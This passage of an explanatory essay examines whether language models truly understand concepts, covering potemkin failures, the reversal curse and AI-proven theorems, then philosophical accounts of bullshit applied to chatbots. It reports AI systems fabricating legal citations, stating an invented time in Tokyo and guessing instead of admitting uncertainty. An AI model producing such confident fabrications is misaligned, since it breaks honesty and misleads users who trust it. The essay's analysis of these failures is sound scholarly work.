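A model could make such errors because its idea of a concept is consistent but slightly wrong, or because its ideas conflict. To find out which, the researchers had models write examples and non-examples of each concept, then asked each model in a separate query to classify what it had written. GPT-4o's two answers conflicted 32% of the time, compared with less than 2% for the reasoning model o3-mini.

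Reasoning models had no such advantage in another test. After answering an exam question correctly, models wrote related questions, answered them and graded the answers. Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then rejected its own answer. Across all the models, the grade differed from the expected one 31% of the time. Such a conflict proves that the model made a mistake somewhere, but one slip in a long answer or in the grading can cause it.

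### How much the failures prove

Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the same tasks to people. The examples they published show errors that people who understood the concept wouldn't make, but they chose the examples for that reason. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. Its author still suspects that people would make fewer errors than the models did, and counts the paper's result as some evidence that models generalise badly.

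The missing comparison matters most for the harder tasks. In one game-theory task, the model had to invent a game with nine possible outcomes, exactly a given number of which were Pareto optimal, meaning that no player could do better without another doing worse. Someone who understood the term perfectly might still need paper and several attempts. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task in game theory, while Claude 3.5 succeeded at every generation task on psychological biases.

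Some of the "wrong" answers may also have been defensible. For the biases, models had to judge whether the writers of 40 Reddit posts showed faults such as "naive cynicism", and an answer counted as correct if it matched what most of three psychologists had said. The models' error rates ranged from 31% to 41%. In game theory, where the answer follows from the definitions, error rates ranged from 9% to about 27%, and DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model of the seven, had the lowest.

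The researchers expected the objection that giving a definition is too easy a test, so they also tried requiring several correct classifications. This improved the models' later performance only modestly. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions correctly, a standard that even someone who is right 95% of the time would meet only about 60% of the time.

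All seven models are old by late-2026 standards, and the evidence on newer ones comes from different tasks. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested models on an economics problem in which competing sellers choose where to set up along a line, like ice-cream vendors on a beach. With standard prompts, GPT-4.1-mini described the right strategy about 30% of the time and never carried it out, while GPT-5-mini described it 37% of the time and carried it out 18.5% of the time. With one other style of prompt, both rates for GPT-5-mini were 25.9%. The standard-prompt results show a gap between stating the strategy and using it, but both models are small and usually failed to state it.

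*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) reports a test of stronger models in an imaginary world where force equals mass times velocity, not mass times acceleration, so an object stops as soon as nobody pushes it. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each had five attempts at working out the rules and using them. In two of its attempts, Claude stated the rules correctly, then dropped or distorted one when it rewrote them for practical use. This failure, in a model from 2026, is close to the original potemkin. The other two models tended to fail at different stages. But in 45 numerical predictions, no model got the direction of an effect right and then used ordinary physics to calculate its size. The study shows that such failures still happen, but 15 attempts are too few to estimate how often.

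### Facts that models recall in one direction

In 2023, Berglund and colleagues described another gap, which they called the reversal curse. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) gives the well-known example. A model that has learned that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer often can't say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, and larger models had the same problem. This looks like a failure to grasp what "mother" means.

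A fair test of whether a model can reverse a fact has to reverse the relation as well as the names. The reversal curse is usually described as learning "A is B" without learning "B is A". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that this shorthand can mislead, because some statements, such as "every robin is a bird", have no valid reversal.

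Even with fair questions, the failure has more to do with how training stores facts than with what the facts mean. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models easily reverse facts that appear in the prompt. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that training on facts in one direction leaves the weights needed for the other direction at zero, so the right answer to a reversed question scores no higher than any wrong one. In controlled experiments, *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) separated word order from the meaning of the relation and found that word order caused the failure. Models trained on facts in both orders answered almost equally well in both directions.

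People have a milder version of the problem. Someone who has practised French vocabulary only from French to English may struggle to translate English into French, but that doesn't mean they don't know what translation is. The reversal curse still limits what a model can recall from its weights, but it is now poor evidence that models don't understand relations such as "mother of".

### Familiar problems with a change

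Psychologists test whether young children understand that other people can have false beliefs. In one version of the test, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the child has to say what the character thinks is inside. GPT-3.5 passed this version, but when Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn, the model often answered as if the label had fooled the character. Keller and Eisenmann report a later study by Pi and colleagues, who traced many of these errors to a gap in the model's knowledge about transparent things. When Pi's team spelled out that the character could see the contents, many of the errors disappeared.

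This suggests that the model could keep track of beliefs but failed to work out what a see-through bag implies. But noticing that a person can see the popcorn is part of working out what that person believes, and the researchers had done that part for the model.

A similar dispute concerns analogies between strings of letters. For example, if ABC becomes ABE, MNO should become MNQ. Webb and colleagues found that models matched or beat the average person on such puzzles, but Lewis and Mitchell found that models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet requires counting positions, which the models did badly without a tool for running code. In their view, the models could identify the analogy but couldn't count well enough to complete it.

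Altering a problem is still a good way to catch memorised answers, as McCoy and colleagues did by changing the shift in a cipher. But the change often makes the problem harder for an unrelated reason, which could explain a lower score. The imaginary physics test is better designed because its altered law, velocity equals force divided by mass, is no harder to calculate with than the real one.

### Competence and performance

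Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence, which is what a system can do under ideal conditions, from performance, which is what it does on a given occasion. A student may perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite competence because of panic. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that people who study language models usually apply the distinction only to a model's successes. These researchers suspect that the successes are tricks, but treat a failure as evidence that the model lacks competence.

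One example compares people and models on sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses. People did better, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. Hu and Frank found that models often seemed to know more grammar when researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" than when researchers asked them which sentence was better. Answering questions about grammar is a separate skill from following it, for people as well as models.

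*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out a related double standard. Researchers often excuse people's mistakes as lapses of attention or memory but expect a model to be almost perfect before they credit it with the same ability. The potemkin study lacks a human score on the same test under the same conditions, which would guard against this.

Queloz and Beckmann describe how a model could fail at a task even when it has a sound mechanism for it. The mechanism may stay inactive, it may work from a garbled version of the case, other mechanisms may outweigh it, or the model may not be able to do enough computation before it must answer. In one study they cite, models that made mistakes balancing brackets contained reliable mechanisms that were outweighed by less reliable ones. Strengthening the reliable ones raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%.

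Their most striking case is the model trained on Manhattan taxi journeys, whose routes implied streets at impossible angles. In 2026, they and Freitas examined its internal activity and found an accurate map of Manhattan. On unusually long trips and forced detours, the model recorded the taxi's position on that map too weakly, so noise could make it act as if the taxi were at another corner and take a wrong route. The wrong map that Vafa's team had reconstructed therefore reflected the model's behaviour rather than its much more accurate internal map.

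Queloz and Beckmann apply the same reasoning to the winter poem. They think "potemkin" is the wrong word because there is something behind the façade: GPT-4o could explain the rhyme scheme and recognise that "soft" broke it. It may have had the concept and failed to apply it, on a model-based account, or had only part of the ability, on an ability-based one. Nobody can tell from the poem alone which internal fault was responsible.

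If every failure can be excused, no result can count against a model. An excuse is credible when removing the supposed obstacle restores performance without giving away the answer, as strengthening the right mechanism did for brackets. Likewise, sceptics who dismiss a success should show that performance collapses without the suspected shortcut, as BERT's did without the clue from "not". An unfamiliar method alone does not disqualify a model. Millière and Rathkopf note that a machine could add by a general procedure that no person uses and still be competent at addition.

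### New theorems

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 solved a problem that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had been working on for several weeks. Knuth wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days" (quoted in Willison, 2026). In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) announced that a research version of Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had improved a longstanding result about how often it holds. In November, Levent Alpöge and Claude produced a full proof, which the Lean community has verified by computer.

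OpenAI released results on 372 problems in October. Aaronson (2026) says in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* that the company had tried its model on about 4,000 problems and used roughly three hours of computing for each one solved. OpenAI retracted a result related to the Hodge conjecture because of a sign error. Many of the other results came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

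Later that month, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) called the week's big news on their blog about computational complexity. The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. There are n statements, each either true or false, and a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The task is to find out whether all the conditions can hold together. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ steps, and the hypothesis was that every method needs at least

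2^(c × n)

steps, where c is some fixed number above zero. The model found a method whose running time grows roughly like

exp(n / √(log n))

according to Aaronson. Ignoring constants, the exponent is about 0.27 times n for a million statements and 0.19 times n for a trillion. It keeps shrinking relative to n, very slowly, and so eventually falls below any fixed c. A computer has checked the proof.

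The model can't have retrieved this answer from its training text, because nobody had found it yet. The text would have favored the opposite answer, since researchers widely assumed the hypothesis was true. Blind trial and error doesn't explain the result either, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. The model could still have combined known techniques, but mathematicians do that too, and much of their work is choosing which techniques to combine.

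On an ability-based account, these results are very strong evidence that the model understands the areas of mathematics they cover. It failed on about nine in ten of the problems, but that hardly counts against it, because communities of experts had failed to solve them too.

The model's explanations are a better reason for doubt. One of OpenAI's results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which says that certain optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, found the paper almost impossible to read without help from AI. The paper relied on earlier work without explaining why that work applied, and many of its citations were irrelevant. This is the reverse of the potemkin pattern, because the model could use the concepts but explained them badly. When Moshkovitz asked GPT-6 Astra to state some of the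 main claims clearly, it did so by combining passages from all over the paper. It could therefore supply at least part of the explanation when asked.

On a model-based account, the proofs are less direct evidence of understanding. Lean can check that every step follows without any grasp of the subject, and a finished proof doesn't show which internal representations led to it. A system would probably need to represent much of the problem's structure to find such a proof, but that is an inference from its success, and nobody has traced it in the model's activity. Anthropic published Claude's explanation of how it reached its August result, but Claude's description of how it added 36 and 59 is a reason to treat that explanation with caution.

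People who think understanding requires consciousness or the right kind of history would not count a proof as evidence of it, because a system with neither could print the same symbols. Proofs also provide little evidence about whether a model understands concepts such as coffee or grief.

A person who refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis could almost certainly teach an introductory course on computational complexity, spot a student's mistake and say which other results needed rechecking. We would take the proof as evidence that they understood the whole subject. That inference assumes that these abilities go together, as they usually do in people. The same kind of assumption failed when GPT-4o chose "soft", so each of the other abilities needs its own test in a model.

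## What philosophers mean by bullshit

The cruise-ship lecturer in the tides example understood his subject well, but he told passengers whatever they would enjoy hearing, true or false. In *On Bullshit*, Frankfurt tried to explain what distinguishes this kind of talk. The essay first appeared in 1986, and Princeton University Press reissued it as a short book in 2005. Frankfurt warned that people often use the word as a loose term of abuse, and that any neat definition would be somewhat arbitrary. Philosophers have since proposed many other definitions, but Zubia Landa (2025), in *On bullshit and lies*, notes that they have yet to agree on one.

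### The orator, the patient and the advertiser

One of Frankfurt's examples is a Fourth of July orator who speaks bombastically about "our great and blessed country" and its divinely guided founders. The orator wants his audience to see him as a patriot with deep thoughts about his country's history. He doesn't really care what they believe about the founders. He isn't lying, because he isn't trying to make them believe anything he thinks is false.

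The second example comes from Fania Pascal, who knew Wittgenstein in Cambridge in the 1930s. After she had her tonsils out, she told him she felt like a dog that had been run over. Wittgenstein was disgusted and replied that she didn't know what such a dog feels like. Frankfurt suspects Wittgenstein may have been joking, but takes the story at face value. Pascal wasn't lying, since she did feel terrible. On Frankfurt's reading, Wittgenstein was bothered that she gave a very specific description of her feeling without caring whether it was accurate. Frankfurt calls this "indifference to how things really are" the essence of bullshit.

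*The weaponization of bullshit* (2022), a post on the Oxford philosophy blog Practical Ethics, argues that Pascal was using an ordinary figure of speech that anyone would understand, and that Wittgenstein pretended to have forgotten how such language works. Frankfurt partly agrees, since he calls Wittgenstein's reaction "absurdly intolerant". The example therefore works only if we imagine, as Frankfurt does, that Wittgenstein took her remark as a serious report. It also suggests that indifference to truth is a fault only where the listener can reasonably expect the truth.

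Bullshit can be carefully crafted. Advertisers use market research, opinion polls and psychological tests to get every word right, but they choose the words for their effect on customers. Bullshit can also be true. Frankfurt compares it to a counterfeit, which may be an exact copy of the real thing but is still fake because of how it was made. The New Republic's *On Bullshit*, a review of the book, describes a president whose statement might well be true, but who would have made it even if it were false.

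### Is bullshit worse than lying?

A liar has to pay attention to the truth. Someone who falsely claims to have spent Tuesday at home must think they know where they really were, and must make the story fit what other people saw. Frankfurt describes liars and honest people as playing on opposite sides of the same game. A bullshitter ignores what is true and can make up the surrounding details too. Frankfurt concludes that "bullshit is a greater enemy of the truth than lies are", because people who keep saying whatever suits them may lose the habit of paying attention to the facts, while liars have to keep it.

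This is a claim about how bullshitting affects people over time, and Frankfurt gives no evidence for it beyond its plausibility. Even if he is right, one piece of bullshit may do less harm than one lie. If you ask the way to the station, a bullshitter may send you in the right direction by luck, but a liar who knows the way will send you in the wrong one.

### Four conditions and their counterexamples

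Sarah Fisher (2024) uses a summary of Frankfurt's view by the philosopher Andreas Stokke, which has four conditions:

1. The bullshitter is indifferent to whether what they say is true or false.
2. The bullshitter is indifferent to what the audience believes.
3. The bullshitter intends to deceive the audience into thinking that they aren't bullshitting.
4. Bullshitting and lying are incompatible.

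Fisher's example is a visiting politician who says, "It is the people who make this town the wonderful place it is." He doesn't know or care whether this is true or whether anyone believes it, as long as people think he is sincere. Critics have found cases that seem to be bullshit but don't meet all of the conditions.

Thomas Carson's best-known case, retold in Cova's *What's Wrong with Bullshit* (2024), challenges the first condition. An interviewer asks a politician who opposes abortion whether she would nominate Supreme Court judges who support *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling that protected abortion rights in the United States. She doesn't want to lose voters who disagree with her, so she replies that many factors matter, that the court is a venerable institution and that she would choose someone with an outstanding legal mind. She avoids saying anything false because she doesn't want to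 be caught out on television, but she still seems to be bullshitting.

Cova adds cases in which the speaker does answer the question. A menu calls fish and potatoes a "tasty fisherman's hodgepodge on a bed of finely crushed puree", and a student who spent two months typing survey answers into a spreadsheet claims on a CV to have been responsible for "data management, integration and integrity". Both writers chose words that fit the facts. A defender of Frankfurt could reply that they don't care about truth for its own sake. Cova points out that, by this standard, a scientist who checks every result carefully only because false theories don't win Nobel Prizes would also be bullshitting. That is hard to accept, so Carson's and Cova's cases seem to show that not all bullshit meets the first condition.

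The second condition fails when the speaker needs the audience to believe something. Stokke and Fallis (2025), in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*, imagine Louise, who wants to sell Tom an umbrella and tells him that it is always raining in Chicago, where he is going. In their story she thinks this is false, but suppose instead that she has no idea what the weather is like. She would then clearly be a bullshitter, yet she would care very much whether Tom believed her, because otherwise he wouldn't buy the umbrella.

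If Pascal's remark counts as bullshit, it is a counterexample to the third condition, since she was hardly trying to deceive Wittgenstein about how much she knew about injured dogs. A cigarette company that likens smokers to brave cowboys doesn't seriously pretend to have looked into how brave smokers are, either. Hicks, Humphries and Slater, who have applied Frankfurt's idea to ChatGPT, call bullshit "hard" if the speaker means to mislead people about the speaker's aims, and "soft" if not.

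If we drop the third condition, however, we need another way to exclude bull sessions and novels. In a bull session, as Frankfurt describes it, friends try out opinions about religion, politics or sex to see how it feels to say them. They aren't much constrained by the truth, but they aren't bullshitting, because nobody pretends to mean everything they say. One solution is to count a statement as bullshit only when the situation calls for a true answer, whatever the speaker intends.

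Frankfurt later rejected the fourth condition. In 2002 he wrote that advertisers generally choose their claims without caring about the truth, and that if they happen to know a claim is false, they are lying as well as bullshitting. In a similar example from Stokke and Fallis, the patriotic orator has researched George Washington's life and firmly believes that the story of him chopping down a cherry tree is false, but she tells it anyway to look patriotic. Someone can know the truth and still be indifferent to it. The cruise-ship lecturer would likewise be both lying and bullshitting whenever he told passengers a story he knew to be false.

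### Would the speaker have said it anyway?

If some liars are also bullshitting, we need a way to tell them from the rest. Stokke and Fallis suggest looking at how a speaker's reasons depend on their beliefs. A speaker, S, who makes a statement, p, is not guided by the truth if both of these hold:

- if S believed that p was true, S would say p for reason R
- if S believed that p was false, S would say p for the same reason R

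In the original story, Louise would tell Tom about the rain to sell the umbrella whether or not she believed it, so she is bullshitting as well as lying. Stokke and Fallis compare her with Jerry, who would rather watch television than go to Ben's for dinner. To avoid hurting Ben's feelings, Jerry says he is having dinner with his mother. If that had been true, he would have said it because it was true, so he is lying without bullshitting.

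The test is attractive because it replaces a vague feeling of indifference with a question about what would happen if the speaker's beliefs changed. But it can be very hard to apply. Jerry and Louise would both say the same words whether or not they believed them, so only their reasons differ. Stokke and Fallis accept that if Jerry's overriding aim were to avoid the dinner, he would arguably be bullshitting too. The test also doesn't count Carson's politician as a bullshitter, since she chooses her words partly because they are true.

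### Inquiry, evidence and character

Stokke and Fallis had dealt with the politician in a 2017 paper by looking at the whole conversation, which they treat as a shared inquiry into how things are, organised around questions such as when the bus leaves. On their account, people bullshit when they offer something as an answer to a question without caring whether their evidence suggests that it is a true or false answer. The politician cares whether each sentence is true but not whether she answers the question. This account keeps Frankfurt's idea of indifference but changes what the speaker is indifferent to.

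Cova objects that the account misses some bullshit and also counts some things that aren't bullshit. It misses the fancy menu because the menu correctly answers the question of what the restaurant serves. Cova's other example is Bob, who has an illness that gives him very good days and very bad ones. His friends are worried and ask how he is because they really want to know, not just as a greeting. But Bob is tired of the question, so he always replies "fine" without thinking about it. The account implies that he is bullshitting, which seems harsh.

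Other philosophers focus on evidence, partly to account for sincere believers in things like astrology. An astrologer may care deeply about the truth but never check whether her predictions come true. Frankfurt's account doesn't cover her, because she isn't indifferent to the truth. Fisher lists several accounts on which bullshitting is speaking without adequate evidence. In a related proposal, Victor Moberger argues that the astrologer's fault is a lack of conscientiousness, since she wants to be right but doesn't check whether she is.

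In *Vices of the Mind* (2019), Quassim Cassam describes a character vice he calls "epistemic insouciance", a casual lack of concern about whether one's claims fit the facts or the evidence. This vice helps to explain why some people bullshit often. It is less useful for judging a single remark, because people sometimes act out of character, as when a usually careful person bullshits at a dinner party.

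Cova's best example against the evidence-based accounts is John, who trusts television documentaries and repeats what he hears in them. In one version, a documentary claims that homeopathy can cure cancer, and in the other it explains that homeopathy doesn't work. John does equally little checking each time, but most of us would call only the first claim bullshit. If trusting a documentary is careless, the evidence-based accounts imply that most of what people say is bullshit, because people learn most things by trusting others. If it isn't careless, they imply that neither of John's claims is bullshit. The difference between the two cases seems to lie in the claims rather than in John.

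Zubia Landa's account is based on responsibility. Liars have to take responsibility for what they say, whereas bullshitters are indifferent to that responsibility. They often get away with their indifference because of the setting, their wording or their social position. The account fits the politician well because her answer was too vague for anyone to hold her to it.

### Bullshit as a kind of text

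In *Deeper into Bullshit* (2002), Cohen argued that Frankfurt had described only one kind of bullshit. The *Oxford English Dictionary* defines the noun both as "nonsense, rubbish" and as "trivial or insincere talk or writing". Frankfurt's account fits the second meaning, which depends on the speaker's state of mind. Cohen was interested in the first, which depends only on what is said or written. He was thinking of academic writing, including the work of some French Marxists.

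Cohen calls this kind of bullshit "unclarifiable", meaning that it is obscure and any attempt to make it clear produces something we wouldn't recognise as a version of the original. An honest person can write such a text or repeat it in good faith. Cohen quotes a sentence by the philosopher Etienne Balibar as a perfect example, but insists that Balibar is an honest thinker. A person who tries to write bullshit may also accidentally write something sensible.

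Cohen offers a simple test, which he credits to Arthur Brown. If adding or removing "not" makes no difference to how plausible a sentence seems, the sentence is unclear. To invent an example, "Absence is the memory of form" sounds about as deep as "Absence is not the memory of form". Cohen accepts that there are other kinds of bullshit, which this test misses, such as arguments that ignore obvious evidence. To exempt good poetry, which may be impossible to paraphrase, he adds that bullshit must lack the power to suggest worthwhile ideas.

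Frankfurt replied in the same year, and the latest edition of his book includes the reply as a postscript. Prospect's *It's all bullshit* (2025) explains that he objected to Cohen's refusal to define "clear", and asked how unclear a text has to be and how anyone could know that it will never become clear. A text that seems absurd may turn out to be original and difficult. These are good reasons to be cautious about calling Hegel a bullshitter, but they matter less when nobody, including the author, can tell a sentence from its opposite. Frankfurt accepted that Cohen had identified another kind of bullshit, but thought the kind he had described himself was more dangerous, because civilised life depends on respect for the difference between true and false.

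Cova also defines bullshit by what the speaker produces, but more broadly. A claim is bullshit if it seems to make an interesting contribution to some inquiry, but someone with basic knowledge of the subject would find it much less interesting on a closer look. The claim might turn out to be meaningless, obviously false, trivial, impossible to support or beside the point. This definition covers the menu, the CV, the politician's answer and the claim about homeopathy. It doesn't cover everything people call bullshitting. In Cova's own example, a public figure who defends correct moral views only to look good is bullshitting the audience, although none of the statements is bullshit.

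### One sentence, six speakers

Suppose someone says or writes, "There was a heron on the library roof this morning." The sentence could be any of the following:

| Kind of statement | Why the person says or writes it |
|---|---|
| Honest error | He mistook a chimney for a heron in the fog |
| Lie | She knows the roof was empty and wants to send a rival birdwatcher to the wrong place |
| Fiction | It is the first line of her novel |
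| Hallucination | He had a high fever and saw a heron that wasn't there |
| Confabulation | Brain damage left a gap in her memory of the morning, and she filled it without realising |
| Bullshit | He never looked at the roof but wants to seem observant |

The people in the error, hallucination and confabulation rows all believe what they say. The first misjudged something they saw, the second perceived something that wasn't there, and the third has a false memory. AI researchers use "hallucination" more loosely, for any false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. The novelist doesn't believe her sentence, but her readers don't expect it to describe a real library.

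According to Kotzee, people assert something false mainly because they are mistaken or lying. The man who never looked at the roof is doing neither. If a heron happened to be there, his sentence would be true but still bullshit on Frankfurt's account. Fisher says that people who form beliefs on poor evidence, such as a bad source, and then express them are not bullshitting for that reason alone, although philosophers who define bullshit by its lack of evidence would disagree.

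### Bullshit without a mind

The table explains each case by what the person believes, remembers or wants. Fisher notes that Frankfurt's account and its main rivals also assume that a bullshitter has mental states. Until recently, philosophers had little reason to question this assumption, because a fluent answer to a question nearly always came from a person.

Cohen's account judges only the text, so it doesn't require a speaker with a mind, and neither does Cova's. Cova mentions psychologists who study how people react to "pseudo-profound bullshit", using sentences from programs such as the New Age Bullshit Generator. These programs assemble sentences at random and have no attitude to the truth, but their output can still be bullshit in Cohen's sense.

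Most chatbot sentences, however, are clear. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is easy to understand but false, and adding "not" makes it true. So although Cohen's account is easy to apply to machines, it doesn't capture critics' usual objection that a model would produce such a sentence whether or not it was true. Frankfurt's account captures that objection, but it describes a speaker who could have cared about the truth.

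## Whether language models bullshit

In the 2024 paper "ChatGPT is bullshit", Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, argued that everything ChatGPT writes is bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, including its true sentences. People had read the paper more than 400,000 times when Times Higher Education covered it in *Blind faith in tech bros driving cheating, say ChatGPT critics*. Other philosophers have since disputed nearly every step of the argument, though several of them agree that chatbots sometimes produce bullshit.

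### A dilemma about intentions

The Glasgow philosophers were reacting to fabrications, such as the court cases that a lawyer cited in a brief after ChatGPT had made them up. They thought "hallucination" was the wrong word for this. Their case for "bullshit" takes the form of a dilemma:

1. Either ChatGPT has intentions or it doesn't.
2. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths, so it is indifferent to whether its sentences are true.
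3. If it has some, they are intentions to produce text that reads as if a person wrote it, so it is still indifferent to whether its sentences are true.
4. Anything a speaker says with indifference to its truth is bullshit.

The three philosophers conclude that ChatGPT bullshits whether or not it has intentions. Hard bullshit requires an intention to mislead people about what one is up to, so if ChatGPT has no intentions, its text is soft bullshit. They are more cautious in claiming that it produces hard bullshit.

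They don't think a chatbot's accuracy shows that it isn't bullshitting. People write more true sentences than false ones, so a likely continuation of a text will often be true. But human bullshitters also say true things, partly because it makes them more convincing. On this view, "The capital of France is Paris" is bullshit when ChatGPT writes it, much as a perfect counterfeit, in Frankfurt's comparison, is still a fake.

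### Rocks and calculators

The Glasgow philosophers themselves raise the objection that a rock can't care about the truth either, yet nobody calls rocks bullshitters. They reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text and seems to make statements independently of its users and designers.

A pocket calculator is harder to exclude. If someone enters 7 × 8, it displays 56, the correct answer. The calculator has no intentions, so by the second premise it is indifferent to the truth. If ChatGPT can be a speaker without having intentions, it is hard to see why the calculator can't, and then 56 is bullshit, which is absurd. The natural reply is that engineers built the calculator to give correct answers, whereas OpenAI built ChatGPT to give convincing ones. This distinction is reasonable, but it means that a lack of concern for truth isn't enough to make something a bullshitter, since the calculator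 has no more concern for truth than ChatGPT does. The argument was supposed to work whatever we think about intentions, but it now depends on a factual claim about what developers design and train models to do.

Fisher doubts the second premise for a different reason. Indifference may be an attitude, not just the absence of one. A man who shrugs when asked who won the football is indifferent to the result, but we wouldn't call his chair indifferent. Frankfurt wrote of a "lack of concern with truth", which suggests an absence, but his examples are people who could have cared, such as the Fourth of July orator, who could have found out what the founders believed. If indifference has to be an attitude, a model without a mind can't be indifferent to anything.

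### Is anyone speaking?

Fisher is willing to set that doubt aside because she sees another problem. Wind in the trees can sound like "shhh", and stones on a beach can happen to spell "hi", but neither the wind nor the stones have said anything. We normally count someone as saying something only if they had the right kind of intention. So if ChatGPT has no intentions, there may be no speaker to be indifferent to the truth. Its lack of intentions, which was supposed to guarantee that it bullshits, would then rule that out.

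The Glasgow philosophers can point out that most writers accept that ChatGPT's sentences have meanings. They add that even someone who agrees with Mallory that the sentences are literally meaningless can talk as if they expressed claims. This supports their case less than it seems to, because a sentence can have a meaning when nobody is saying it, as the sentences in a phrasebook on a shop shelf do.

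In *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm*, Tigard (2025) argues that recent accounts conclude too quickly that models are bullshitting. According to a summary on the blog that carries the abstract, Tigard accepts that a model's text may resemble bullshit but denies that the model is a bullshitter, because it lacks the aims that Frankfurt's bullshitters have. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), by contrast, treats AI systems as agents that can bullshit "in Frankfurt's full sense" and proposes a way to measure how much they do it.

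Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, object that the definition of soft bullshit mentions the speaker's "agenda", and ChatGPT has no agenda. This objection is weak, because the definition requires only that the speaker not intend to mislead anyone about an agenda, and something with no agenda meets that condition. They also object more broadly that "bullshitting" is a metaphor from human life, and that a metaphor fails when the two things it compares are too different. "Snakes are just big worms", for example, leaves out that snakes can kill. But the Glasgow philosophers say they use "bullshit" in a technical sense. If so, we should judge their claim by whether ChatGPT fits the definition, not by how closely it resembles a person.

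### What developers train models to do

The claim about design was easier to defend in 2024 than it is now. Later that year, Slater, Humphries and Hicks wrote *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* for general readers in Scientific American. They describe training as prediction followed by human trainers judging whether the output is sensible, and conclude that "nothing about the process checks whether the text is true".

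That is a fair description of pretraining, but not of the automatic checks that developers now use to train reasoning models. The 2024 paper mentions OpenAI's plans to train models in step-by-step reasoning, but doubts that this would completely solve the problem and questions whether the result would still count as a language model. A Scientific American article by the same authors also said there was little reason to connect a chatbot's output with any internal representation. The experiments on Othello, and on Dallas and Austin, are good evidence against that claim.

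*The intellectual bankruptcy of anti-AI academic alarmism* makes the reverse mistake when it rejects the comparison with Frankfurt's bullshitter partly on the grounds that generative AI is "accuracy-driven". Developers reward accuracy directly in some subjects, but in many others they reward answers that raters prefer or that another model scores highly.

The Glasgow philosophers' own theory of functions can also be used against them. They compare training to artificial selection, argue that selection gives a system functions, and conclude that ChatGPT's function is to imitate human speech. But Coelho Mollo and Millière use the same kind of reasoning to argue that training which favours accurate answers gives a model's internal states the function of tracking the facts. A model's states could have that function when it does algebra but not when it writes restaurant reviews.

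Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, concludes that the argument from Frankfurt has implausible implications and is incoherent in its broader aims. He distinguishes several theories of function and uses them to explain what language models are for, drawing on the philosopher Larry Wright's 1973 theory and on Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas, who connect an artefact's function with the plan for using it. He also thinks that earlier critics, including Fisher and Tigard, met the argument on its own terms only in part or not at all.

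Rewarding correct answers doesn't make a model admit when it has no answer, however. OpenAI researchers argued in 2025 that models make things up because training and testing usually reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, as Wyatt notes in *Output first*. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer loses k points. If the model has a probability p of being right, the average score for guessing is

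p − (1 − p) × k

which is above zero whenever p is greater than k / (1 + k). If wrong answers cost nothing, k is 0 and even a 1% chance of being right makes it worth guessing. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, guessing pays only when the chance is above 75%. A model trained without a penalty is like a student in an exam with no negative marking. The student has a good reason to learn the subject, and an equally good reason to bluff on the questions they can't answer.

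DeVilling (2025) argues in *The Polite Liar* that RLHF produces "bullshit without bullshitter". On this view, a process can generate bullshit if it rewards statements for sounding convincing, regardless of whether they are true, even if nobody in the process has a bullshitter's state of mind. In one of DeVilling's examples, a user asked a commercial chatbot for the time in Tokyo, and it answered 3:47 PM. When the user pointed out that it had no access to a clock, it apologised and admitted that it should not have given a time.

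This account avoids the dispute about intentions. But DeVilling goes too far in claiming that truth plays no part in the reward, since raters usually mark down errors they recognise. The claim is more plausible for questions that raters can't check. "Liar" is also an odd word for the title, since DeVilling agrees with Frankfurt that a liar has to pay attention to the truth.

As a remedy, DeVilling proposes rewarding confidence only when the evidence supports it. This would require more than accurate internal probabilities. Suppose a model assigns each of 50 answers a 70% chance of being right, and 35 of them are. Its probabilities are accurate, but if it states all 50 answers as plain facts, a user who trusts it will be wrong 15 times without warning.

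### Fisher's test: did anything check the answer?

Fisher wants to keep Frankfurt's idea without assuming that a model has a mind or says anything. She defines "mindless bullshitting" as issuing a claim in reply to a fact-seeking prompt without having assessed whether the claim is true. This definition excludes fiction, because someone who asks for a story about a dragon isn't seeking facts. It also excludes wind and stones, which don't answer questions, and calculators, if their arithmetic counts as assessing the answer.

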